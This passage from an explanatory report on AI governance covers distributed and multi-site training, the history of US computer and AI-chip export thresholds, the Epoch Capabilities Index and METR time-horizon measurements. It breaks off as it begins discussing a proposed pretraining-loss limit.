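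INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 computers to train an existing 32-billion-parameter model further with reinforcement learning. This method suits slow connections because most of the computers only generate attempts at problems and don't exchange gradients. They can also use a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. In INTELLECT-2, these computers used four times as much computing as the machines that updated the model. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting, so it is not evidence about training across sites.

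The largest internet pretraining run with a published account appears to be Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). It trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out to about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with eight Nvidia B200 chips could join, and at least 70 participants contributed over the run. A scoring system tested participants' updates to the model and chose up to 20 to merge each round. Participants cut traffic 146-fold by sending only the largest 64 of every 4,096 values in an update, rounded to 2 bits, and saving the rest for later rounds. A 20-minute round of training needed only 70 seconds of merging, although the model was seven times the size of INTELLECT-1.

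Neither run has a counterpart trained on the same data in a single cluster, so the comparisons below, from Lidin and colleagues' tests, are rough. The operation counts are calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens. The MMLU prompts included no worked examples, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones for Llama 3 and Chinchilla.

| Model | Where trained | Training compute (FLOP) | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
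|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Internet | 6.0 × 10^22 | 44.8% | 70.3% | 32.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | One cluster | 8.4 × 10^22 | 45.1% | 76.2% | 41.7% |
| Consilience (40B) | Internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | 31.1% | 63.7% | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 56.8% | 80.6% | 67.1% |
| K2 Diamond (65B) | One cluster | 5.5 × 10^23 | 53.8% | 82.9% | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 8.4 × 10^23 | 57.4% | 84.3% | 65.6% |

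Covenant-72B roughly matches Llama 2 70B with a little over half the operations. But Llama 2 came out in 2023, and methods and data had improved a great deal by 2026. Lidin and colleagues attribute the differences in scores mainly to data and training recipes. An early version of Consilience, from the company Nous Research, scored lower than INTELLECT-1 on all seven of the tests that Lidin and colleagues ran, despite using nearly five times the operations, and its MMLU score is no better than guessing. Nobody can tell from these scores how much of its poor performance came from training over the internet.

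A later run, Pluralis-8B, used 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fifteenth of Covenant-72B's total. *Agora* (2026) describes the run, which took place in public over 40 days in May and June 2026. The company 0G Labs (2026) claims the record for parameter count with a 107-billion-parameter model that it says it trained with China Mobile in July 2025. Parameter count alone doesn't determine how many operations the training took.

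### How far it could grow

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest models, such as Grok 4. Compute for the internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

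Epoch AI expects no training run over the internet to reach the frontier this decade, and thinks the shortage will be of chips, not bandwidth. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, which simulates proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak. That is twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to build a site for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these cases Epoch AI infers that internet networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, which would let the twentyfold growth continue for three to six years.

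The most recent growth looks slower than twentyfold a year. Covenant-72B used about eight times as many operations as INTELLECT-1, some 15 months later. That is roughly fivefold a year, the same as the frontier's pace, so the gap would not close at that rate. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but including Pluralis-8B does not make the growth look faster.

### Sites that one company connects

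In the biggest multi-site runs, companies can keep all the chips synchronised because they connect their own buildings with dedicated fibre. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 across several, according to Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) in *ScaleAcross Explorer*. The Llama 4 chips still exchanged gradients at every step, but Meta arranged the work so that only 11.3% of the traffic crossed between buildings. Li and colleagues consider only methods that leave the result of training unchanged, so that distance can't complicate debugging. A run like this loses no capability compared with a single-building run that uses the same number of operations, because the chips do the same arithmetic.

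The main reason to spread training across sites is power. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are all developing networks to join distant sites. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Meta plans for regions more than 200 kilometres apart, where the links are slower and the delays longer. If companies eventually turn to DiLoCo for such distances, using only a handful of large sites would keep them in the range where Charles and colleagues found the smallest penalties.

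*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that a single large data centre is easy to detect and that few companies own one. Regulators whose rules target such facilities will therefore find it harder to detect training spread across many sites.

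## Export limits on supercomputers and AI chips

In 1991 the United States began using a single number, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), to decide which computers were powerful enough to need special export controls. Since 2022 it has sorted AI chips in a similar way. Both limits apply to hardware rather than to AI models. Officials have had to keep changing them because buyers could get much the same computing power from permitted hardware.

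### Rating a supercomputer

In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to control exports of the fastest computers, which they listed by name. In 1991 they replaced the list with a limit based on composite theoretical performance (CTP), according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government. Exporters calculated a machine's CTP from the theoretical number of operations each processor could do per second. The formula counted both whole-number and decimal arithmetic, adjusted for the length of the numbers, and combined the processors' figures into one total, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters did not have to run a program, because the governments did not want a rating that depended on software.

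| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer, with safeguards that varied by country |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The same |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | Countries of concern, including China, Russia and India |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in those countries |

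The limit rose almost a thousandfold in under 11 years, mainly because ordinary machines kept catching up with it. The US government chose 28,000 MTOPS in 2000 because it expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be on general sale within months. The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress, objected that general availability was a poor guide to danger. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found 172 known military uses that had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The president's report justifying the change discussed only 22 of them.

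Goodman and colleagues had proposed a more principled way to choose the number. The lower bound was the speed of the fastest machine that governments could not realistically keep from spreading, which they put at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. The upper bound was the speed needed for the least demanding group of military tasks that required a faster machine. They found one such group, in research and development, at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, which included detailed military weather forecasts, at about 10,000. A limit between the bounds would restrict the computers needed for those tasks. But many of the military research tasks they examined needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, and they considered the computing needed to design a working nuclear weapon already impossible to control.

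Their lower bound depended on judgements about size, price, sales and how easily buyers could upgrade a machine. Silicon Graphics, for example, sold a two-processor computer for $128,000 that a customer could expand to 18 processors without the company's help. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised the study for lacking evidence that such machines were uncontrollable. That criticism soon mattered less, because by the end of the decade American companies were planning to sell single chips above 2,000 MTOPS, according to a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that now runs export controls.

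### Clusters of ordinary computers

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that share a task over a network, so each computer can be below the export limit while the group is far above it. GAO reported that by 2000 people had used readily available parts to build clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30% to their cost.

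Countries facing the controls had already been building large machines out of weaker processors. In 1986 India received an American Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting, but its safeguards kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers turned to commercial processors and in 1992 introduced the Param 8600, which had a peak speed of 1.5 billion operations per second with 64 processors.

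A cluster's rating overstates what it can do on many tasks. Goodman and colleagues found that clusters did well when each computer could work mostly alone, as in image analysis or running the same calculation on many sets of data. They did badly on weather prediction and other problems whose processors constantly needed one another's results, because their links were 10 to 100 times worse than those inside a supercomputer. Slow links also make it harder to train a single AI model across a cluster. GAO cites an estimate that clusters performed up to a third as well as the best parallel supercomputers. If that estimate compares machines with equal ratings, which GAO does not specify, a 70,000-MTOPS cluster performed at best like a 23,000-MTOPS supercomputer, and the new limit restricted more than it appeared to.

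This is why Goodman and colleagues did not want clusters to set the limit for supercomputers. GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective, and quoted an analysis from Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, that warned of "a false sense of security". Each position is right for some tasks, because a limit could still deny a country good weather models but could no longer deny it large amounts of computing for tasks that were easily split among machines. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that controls remained viable but were much weaker than before.

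GAO also listed possible replacements for MTOPS. One was a standard test program called Linpack, but its results changed with the operating system, and industry representatives expected designers to tune machines to any official test. Another was to control any computer on the public list of the world's 500 fastest, so that the limit would rise automatically.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

In 2006 the United States replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), after 40 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, had agreed on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that CTP overrated cheap clusters relative to vector computers, which apply each instruction to a list of numbers at once and were especially useful for military simulation. CTP also counted arithmetic on short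 numbers, which ordinary processors could by then do very fast for video and sound. Counting it could double a machine's apparent ability at scientific work.

APP counts only decimal arithmetic on long, 64-bit numbers and multiplies each processor's speed by a weight:

APP = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

The new APP limit was 0.75, with speeds measured in trillions of operations per second. A vector machine reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second. A machine with ordinary processors reached it at 2.5 trillion, because its speed was multiplied by 0.3. That factor was a rough average of how much less ordinary machines achieved on real tasks, so APP partly reflected sustained performance without requiring a test. Officials had also considered measuring memory and links, but rejected this because the terms were hard to define and the data were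 often trade secrets.

U.S. officials set the limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops partly because Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts were already among the world's 500 fastest computers. The limit became outdated as quickly as earlier ones had. A single Nvidia H100, which performs about 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second, would exceed it more than tenfold.

### Speed, links and density in AI chips

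APP is a poor measure for AI because developers train models mostly on short numbers, the kind of arithmetic that officials removed from the formula in 2006. For AI chips the United States therefore uses total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 does 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers but has the same TPP, so a company cannot change the rating by switching between those formats. Training compute totals do not adjust for number format.

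The October 2022 rule restricted sales to China of chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The older A100, with a TPP of about 5,000, was just over the TPP threshold. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the 16-bit speed of the A100 and H100 but had links of 400 gigabytes per second. Chinese companies could buy these legally, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, setting aside part of each chip to manage data traffic between chips.

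In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the link test. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that the Bureau added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips. Suppose a chip has a TPP of 6,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres, a density of 7.5. Cutting it in half gives two chips with a TPP of 3,000 each, below the old threshold, but their density is still 7.5. The new rule covers any chip with a density of at least 5.92 and a TPP of at least 1,600, so it covers both halves. Quarters would not be covered, with a TPP of 1,500 each, but a buyer would then need four times as many chips and the links to join them.

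Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) gives a second band of limits for weaker chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just short of both, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It had 15% of the H100's TPP but faster memory, which matters more than arithmetic speed when a model is generating text. The H20 could therefore be much more than 15% as useful as the H100 for running a finished model. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to the fast memory that AI chips use, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* (2024) describes.

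### The rules in late 2026

| Hardware | Limit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger AI chips | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 | Licence needed for China and other restricted countries, and for their companies abroad |
| Weaker AI chips | TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2 | Licence needed, with easier terms for some sales |
| Chips that China and Macau may be able to buy | TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second | Officials consider applications case by case |
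| Remote use of data centres | More than 12 million TPP in total | Licence needed to supply the data centre, wherever it is |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced the case-by-case reviews in January. It loosened the policy considerably, since the limit of 21,000 is more than four times the TPP at which a chip needs a licence. The Bureau names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of qualifying chips. The MI325X has a TPP of roughly 20,900, so officials seem to have set the limit to fit products already on sale, much as they did in 2000. Sellers must also meet conditions, including independent testing of the chips in the United States.

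The limit on remote use took effect on 19 November 2026. Before then, Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in other countries without importing any. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, to companies headquartered in China or another restricted country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the total includes linked data centres, such as sites that share resources or balance their workloads. This directly addresses the cluster problem by adding up the small parts. A company could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected owners and train one model across them with infrequent merging, though it is unclear whether those sites would then count as linked.

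### Rated speed, sustained speed and results

The speed a chip sustains on a real task falls short of its rating by an amount that depends on the task, the links and the software. In 1997 a group of government, industry and academic experts found that machines' delivered performance could differ from their MTOPS rating by a factor of two. DeepSeek's figures for V3 imply that each H800 chip sustained about 330 trillion operations per second (3.3 × 10^24 operations divided by 2.79 million chip-hours), a third of its 16-bit rating. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, and the same speed is only a sixth of the chip's 8-bit rating.

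The ability a developer gets from those operations varies even more. V3 roughly matched the largest Llama 3 model on MMLU with less than a tenth of the training operations. A chip limit can reduce the operations available to a developer, but it can't control how much ability each operation produces. Goodman and colleagues saw the same problem in the 1990s. They noted the common claim that scientists with poor hardware compensate by writing better algorithms. They thought this would reduce the computing that some military tasks required, but they had no good way to measure the effect.

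### What carries over to training totals

Like fixed training thresholds, the export limits became outdated, but mainly because fast chips became cheap and common rather than because methods improved. Splitting the work across a thousand weak chips can get around a limit on individual chips, but not a training threshold, because the total number of operations stays the same.

The biggest difference is that a chip limit restricts speed, while a training threshold applies to total computation. Chips totaling 12 million TPP, running at 40% of their rated speed, perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations on 16-bit numbers in 90 days and about 9.5 × 10^24 in a year, just under the European threshold. A company willing to wait can therefore do a large training run on a modest number of chips, so a limit on chips mostly determines how long the run takes.

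Hardware limits cover computing that training totals leave out, such as experiments, long answers and teams of agents. The remote-use rule applies to all of this, except for commercial recommendation systems such as those of online shops. But the rule gives officials no information about which models are dangerous, and once a company has trained a model, it can copy the parameters to any country.

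The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 combined limits on chips with a licence requirement for exporting the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025) describes. It also capped many countries at 790 million TPP through 2027, or nearly 50,000 H100s. By the same arithmetic as above, that is enough for about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, so a capped country could still have trained a model above the rule's 10^26 threshold. The Trump administration never enforced the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule rescinded it, including the control on parameters.

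## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one score for ability

The thresholds discussed so far count inputs. Another approach is to test finished models and combine the results into one number. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from scores on 41 benchmarks. Training compute did worst at comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train, but the index places it well ahead. However, a single score can hide large differences between models, and it depends on which tests are included.

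### How the score comes out of the tests

The method comes from the theory of exams and questionnaires. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes a family of models that link a trait nobody can observe directly, such as stress or knowledge, to the answers people give. Ho and colleagues adapted it to AI, and the index uses their version. Each AI model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

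expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0% to 100%. When a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, scores climb from near zero to near perfect over a narrow range of ability.

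Ho and colleagues fixed their scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4.5 has an ability of 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts scores of 89% and 93% on WinoGrande, a difference of only four points. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, they would score 23% and 61%.

A program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. It starts with each one at zero and adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. The fit can still compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If models A and B have scores on an old benchmark, and B and C have scores on a newer one, B's scores link A to C.

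The method helps most when models have taken different tests, because it doesn't mark a model down for taking harder ones. If every model took every test, it would add little to a plain average. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) applied a simpler version of the theory to individual questions and found that estimated ability ranked models in the same order as their average scores did.

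The published index uses a more readable scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The pace that Ho and colleagues measured for leading models equals roughly 13 to 16 points a year on that scale. Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if its own results have not changed. A law that used the index as a threshold would have to specify which version applies.

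### Two models, one score

Suppose there are only two benchmarks, one for coding and one for mathematics, both with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 2.10 |
| B | 30% | 80% | 2.10 |
| C | 55% | 55% | 2.10 |

Because the two tests have equal difficulties and slopes, the formula predicts the same score on both. The average, 55%, gives the smallest squared error and corresponds to an ability of 2.10. All three models therefore tie, although a software company would want A and a mathematician would want B.

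The tie also depends on how the tests are divided up. If somebody split the coding benchmark into two equally difficult halves and entered them separately, A would have scores of 80%, 80% and 30%. Its ability would rise to 2.27, and B's would fall to 1.93. That gap of 0.34 is equivalent to about seven months of progress among leading models, even though no model's answers would have changed. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which arises because they use each benchmark's average score. Fitting results on individual questions would avoid it, but many benchmarks have no published results at that level.

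### The next dimension

Real models are less lopsided than A and B. Among benchmarks with more than 25 results, the single ability score explained 71% of the variation in scores on average, and among those with more than 40 it explained 81%. The remaining variation is partly noise and partly specialisation. On SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairing real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its ability score predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests understanding of images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

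Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for such patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the combination of benchmark scores along which models differ most, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation. Ho and colleagues report that two components explained most of the variance. The first was close to the index itself. The second, which Burnham named "Claudiness", combined strength in coding with weakness in vision and mathematics.

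The second component probably reflects what companies chose to train for, so it could change if their priorities change. It is also a reason to be cautious when using an index to rank models with unusual training. The smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models, for example, was far better at mathematics than at programming, so its rank would depend heavily on how many mathematics tests the index included.

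### The Bayesian version

In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it estimates the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives two reasons: better-justified estimates of uncertainty, and the ability to compare models directly. The older method produced one best value for each ability, while a Bayesian model produces a range of plausible values, weighted by how well they fit the data. This makes it possible to estimate how likely it is that one model is better than another, which a two-point difference does not show on its own.

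The index is sensitive to how Epoch AI treats perfect scores, according to *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026). The logistic curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so a perfect score implies infinite ability. The usual remedy is to "clip" the score, replacing it with one just below 100%. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, a score of 99% implies an ability 1.5 above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% implies 2.3 above it. That difference equals well over a year of progress at the frontier. A model's other scores would keep its estimate lower, but less so for the strongest models, which have the most perfect scores.

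### Ability measured in hours of human work

An index score has no natural unit. METR's time horizon, mentioned earlier, does. To estimate it, METR collected tasks, timed people doing them, and had AI agents attempt the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes the first suite, with 170 tasks. The success rates then go into another logistic curve:

chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

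Here t is the time a task takes people, h is the model's time horizon and β is a slope fitted for each model. The model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task exactly as long as its horizon. With a horizon of four hours and a slope of 1, it succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The index uses almost the same formula, but infers difficulty from the models' scores instead of taking it from human times.

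The two measures agree well. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating ability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both measures, then tested it on the rest, where the index explained 85% of the variation. Among the 18 benchmarks with enough data for the same test, the median explained 62%. Their formula gives GPT-4.5 a horizon of about 23 minutes and GPT-5 about three hours. This is good evidence that the index captures more than the quirks of its own tests, but weaker evidence about ability in general, because both measures rely heavily on work that a program can check.

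One of the time horizon's main developers, writing for METR (2026), explained that it measures the amount of human labour an AI can replace half the time. People often misread it as the length of time an AI can work alone, but the AI usually finishes the work much faster. The developer also warned that individual estimates are imprecise.

A reanalysis in November supports that warning. METR had treated the average time of successful human attempts as exact, although on some tasks few people tried or nobody succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty in these times in the calculation. The time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the spread between people. Counting failed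 human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The trend is therefore better established than any single figure. However, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the trend too, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test that.

METR also has a combined score, the METR Capability Index, which is more like the ECI than like the time horizon. A combined score can in principle include results from tasks without human completion times, and it can keep rising after the longest timed tasks have become easy. However, it can't directly show how much work a model would save.

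### Why abilities are getting harder to measure

In early 2026, METR's task suite started to become too easy to measure the most capable models precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few tasks that long, and METR had only estimated how long many of them take humans. When a model succeeds on nearly every task, the upper end of the fitted curve is poorly constrained. METR (2026) had already enlarged the suite in January, from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

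The full title of the November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones in which success is a matter of judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes two of the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but they placed newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

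Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Timing people on a task that takes weeks is slow and expensive. The result also depends on who does the scoring, and a scale with a threshold in the middle can't show whether progress is steady or speeding up.

Reinforcement learning makes this worse because, like benchmarks, it works best where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI found the recent speed-up in programming and mathematics and warned that it might not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify. An index built mostly from checkable tests will therefore tend to overstate general progress, even if every test in it is sound.

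### Full marks and the choice of tests

Epoch AI says benchmarks usually saturate within one to three years. This is a smaller problem for the index than for a single test, because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks and link them to the old ones through models tested on both. Keeping the old benchmarks lets Epoch AI place models from several years on one scale.

Linking benchmarks together delays saturation, but it leaves the newest models with the least certain scores. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because almost every model does badly on them. They also note that some benchmarks have many wrong answers in their answer keys, which lowers the highest score a model can achieve.

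A developer can also publish only the results that make its model look good. Epoch AI counters this by running some benchmarks itself and taking other results from independent leaderboards, which report them whether or not they are favorable. It scores a model only if it has at least four results. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Google DeepMind funded their paper, but Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently.

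Developers can also train towards particular benchmarks. Epoch AI has some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, so the index may understate how far those models trail closed ones. If so, the index-based estimate of an average seven-month gap between Chinese and American models is too low. In October 2026 Epoch AI announced an initiative to audit benchmarks (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Audits should find faulty questions but are less likely to reveal that a company trained its model on questions similar to the benchmark's.

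Anyone who distrusts the collection of tests can fix most of these faults by leaving some tests out or weighting them differently and fitting the curve again, which isn't possible with compute totals. But scores still come too late for a rule that requires notice before training. Epoch AI also notes that compute figures for closed models are scarce, which makes it hard to measure how much better the index tracks ability than compute does.

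### Dangerous skills inside an average

Suppose an index contains 40 benchmarks, all with the same difficulty and a slope of 2. A model scores 50% on 39 of them and 10% on the fortieth, which tests whether it can break into computer systems. If a new version scores 90% on that test and the same as before on the rest, its average score rises from 49% to 51% and its estimated ability rises by 0.04. Leading models gain that much in less than a month, so a regulator who followed only the index would have no reason to examine the new version more closely.

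Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their field. Some, such as the protein model ESM3, can't get a score at all because they can't answer questions about software or history.

Epoch AI addresses this by publishing separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The mathematics and software engineering scores use subsets of the general index's benchmarks. The cybersecurity score also uses many tests that the general index leaves out, and a model can have a cybersecurity score without a general one. To avoid scores that are mostly noise, Epoch AI scores a model in a field only if it has at least two results there between 5% and 95%.

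These scores help measure hacking ability but not biological weapons ability, for which Epoch AI lists no separate score. Even a field score is an average. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the hardest task a model completes may be a better measure of the danger than its typical result. Supporters of the index can fairly reply that it was never meant to find specific dangerous skills, since Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test. For the same reason, the index shouldn't be the only trigger for safety testing. A high score is a good reason to test a model for dangerous skills, but a low score doesn't show that the tests are unnecessary.

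### Naam's case against the charts

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that forecasts based on the index greatly overstate the length of real tasks that AI agents can complete. The forecasts use the rule of thumb that five points on the index double the time horizon. Naam compares them with company records of how often agents succeeded at tasks that staff had given them. He estimates that agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. By his estimate, the forecasts were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

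Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for vague or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. METR had expected some gap, because its human times come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. Naam's gaps are three to four times larger than that, and Naam finds that they are growing.

OpenAI's own figures complicate the claim about growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's formula can convert each month's pair of rates into a time horizon if the midpoint of each range is used as the task length.

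| Month in 2026 | Length of task at 50% success | Length of task at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| March | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October | about 2 hours 15 minutes | about 16 minutes |

This rough calculation uses two figures for each month, and the last column extrapolates to task lengths far shorter than those used to calculate it. Still, the October result matches Naam's 16 minutes. The horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's own tests, while the horizon at 80% barely changed. Naam and the forecasters can both be right because they are using different levels of reliability.

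The flat column suggests that short real tasks often fail for reasons that have little to do with length. A researcher's request may leave out something everyone in the office knows, or the agent may lack access to a file, whereas benchmark tasks come with complete instructions and working tools. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

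The tasks staff choose could also distort the company records. People tend to give an assistant harder work as it improves, and a task's difficulty depends on more than its estimated length. If OpenAI's researchers gave their agents harder tasks between March and October, the agents improved by more than the success rates show. OpenAI does not report enough to tell whether this happened.

The gap matters little for ranking models if they fall in roughly the same order on tests as in real work. But the index is a poor way to judge whether AI can already run a research project unaided.

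### Anthropic's private index

Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI. According to the explanatory page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it uses the same statistical method with a different set of benchmarks, some public and some internal. It also includes models that Anthropic has not released. Outsiders have no shared benchmark scores for converting one scale to the other, so they can't compare a 160 on one with a 160 on the other.

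Other companies can't train on the private tests because they have never seen the questions, and Anthropic can write harder tests as soon as models score near the maximum on the old ones. The drawback is that Anthropic chooses the tests, trains the models and publishes the results.

The main result of METR's heavily redacted study, a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's scores, depends partly on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that the figure was about 1.7 with fewer of these models included, and that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in pace. Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate varies more with METR's choice of method than its confidence interval suggests.

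Changes of pace are hard to detect with any index of this kind. Ho and colleagues generated artificial test results to check how well their method could spot a doubling in the rate of progress. With a realistic amount of noise, the method took two to three months to detect the doubling. In data with no change of pace, it falsely reported one 38% of the time on average. That error rate does not apply directly to METR's analysis, because METR used a different procedure and could compare the scores with interviews and internal records. The causes of the acceleration are also disputed. METR attributes it mainly to AI's help with research, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it.

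Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, has used the AECI to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate converts a private score into METR's measure of task length in hours, and METR's own measurements are least certain for tasks that long.

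## Pretraining loss as a common limit: OpenAI's proposal and the replies

A capability index can score a model only after its developer has finished it. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limiting AI development by pretraining loss, which developers can see much earlier. Because a lower loss is better, the limit would be a floor that companies promise not to go below until they can better understand and monitor their models. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures and argued that a limit based on loss alone would restrain the wrong models.

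### From probabilities to perplexity

For each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Only the probability of the token that actually came next enters the loss. Log-perplexity, another name for this loss, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

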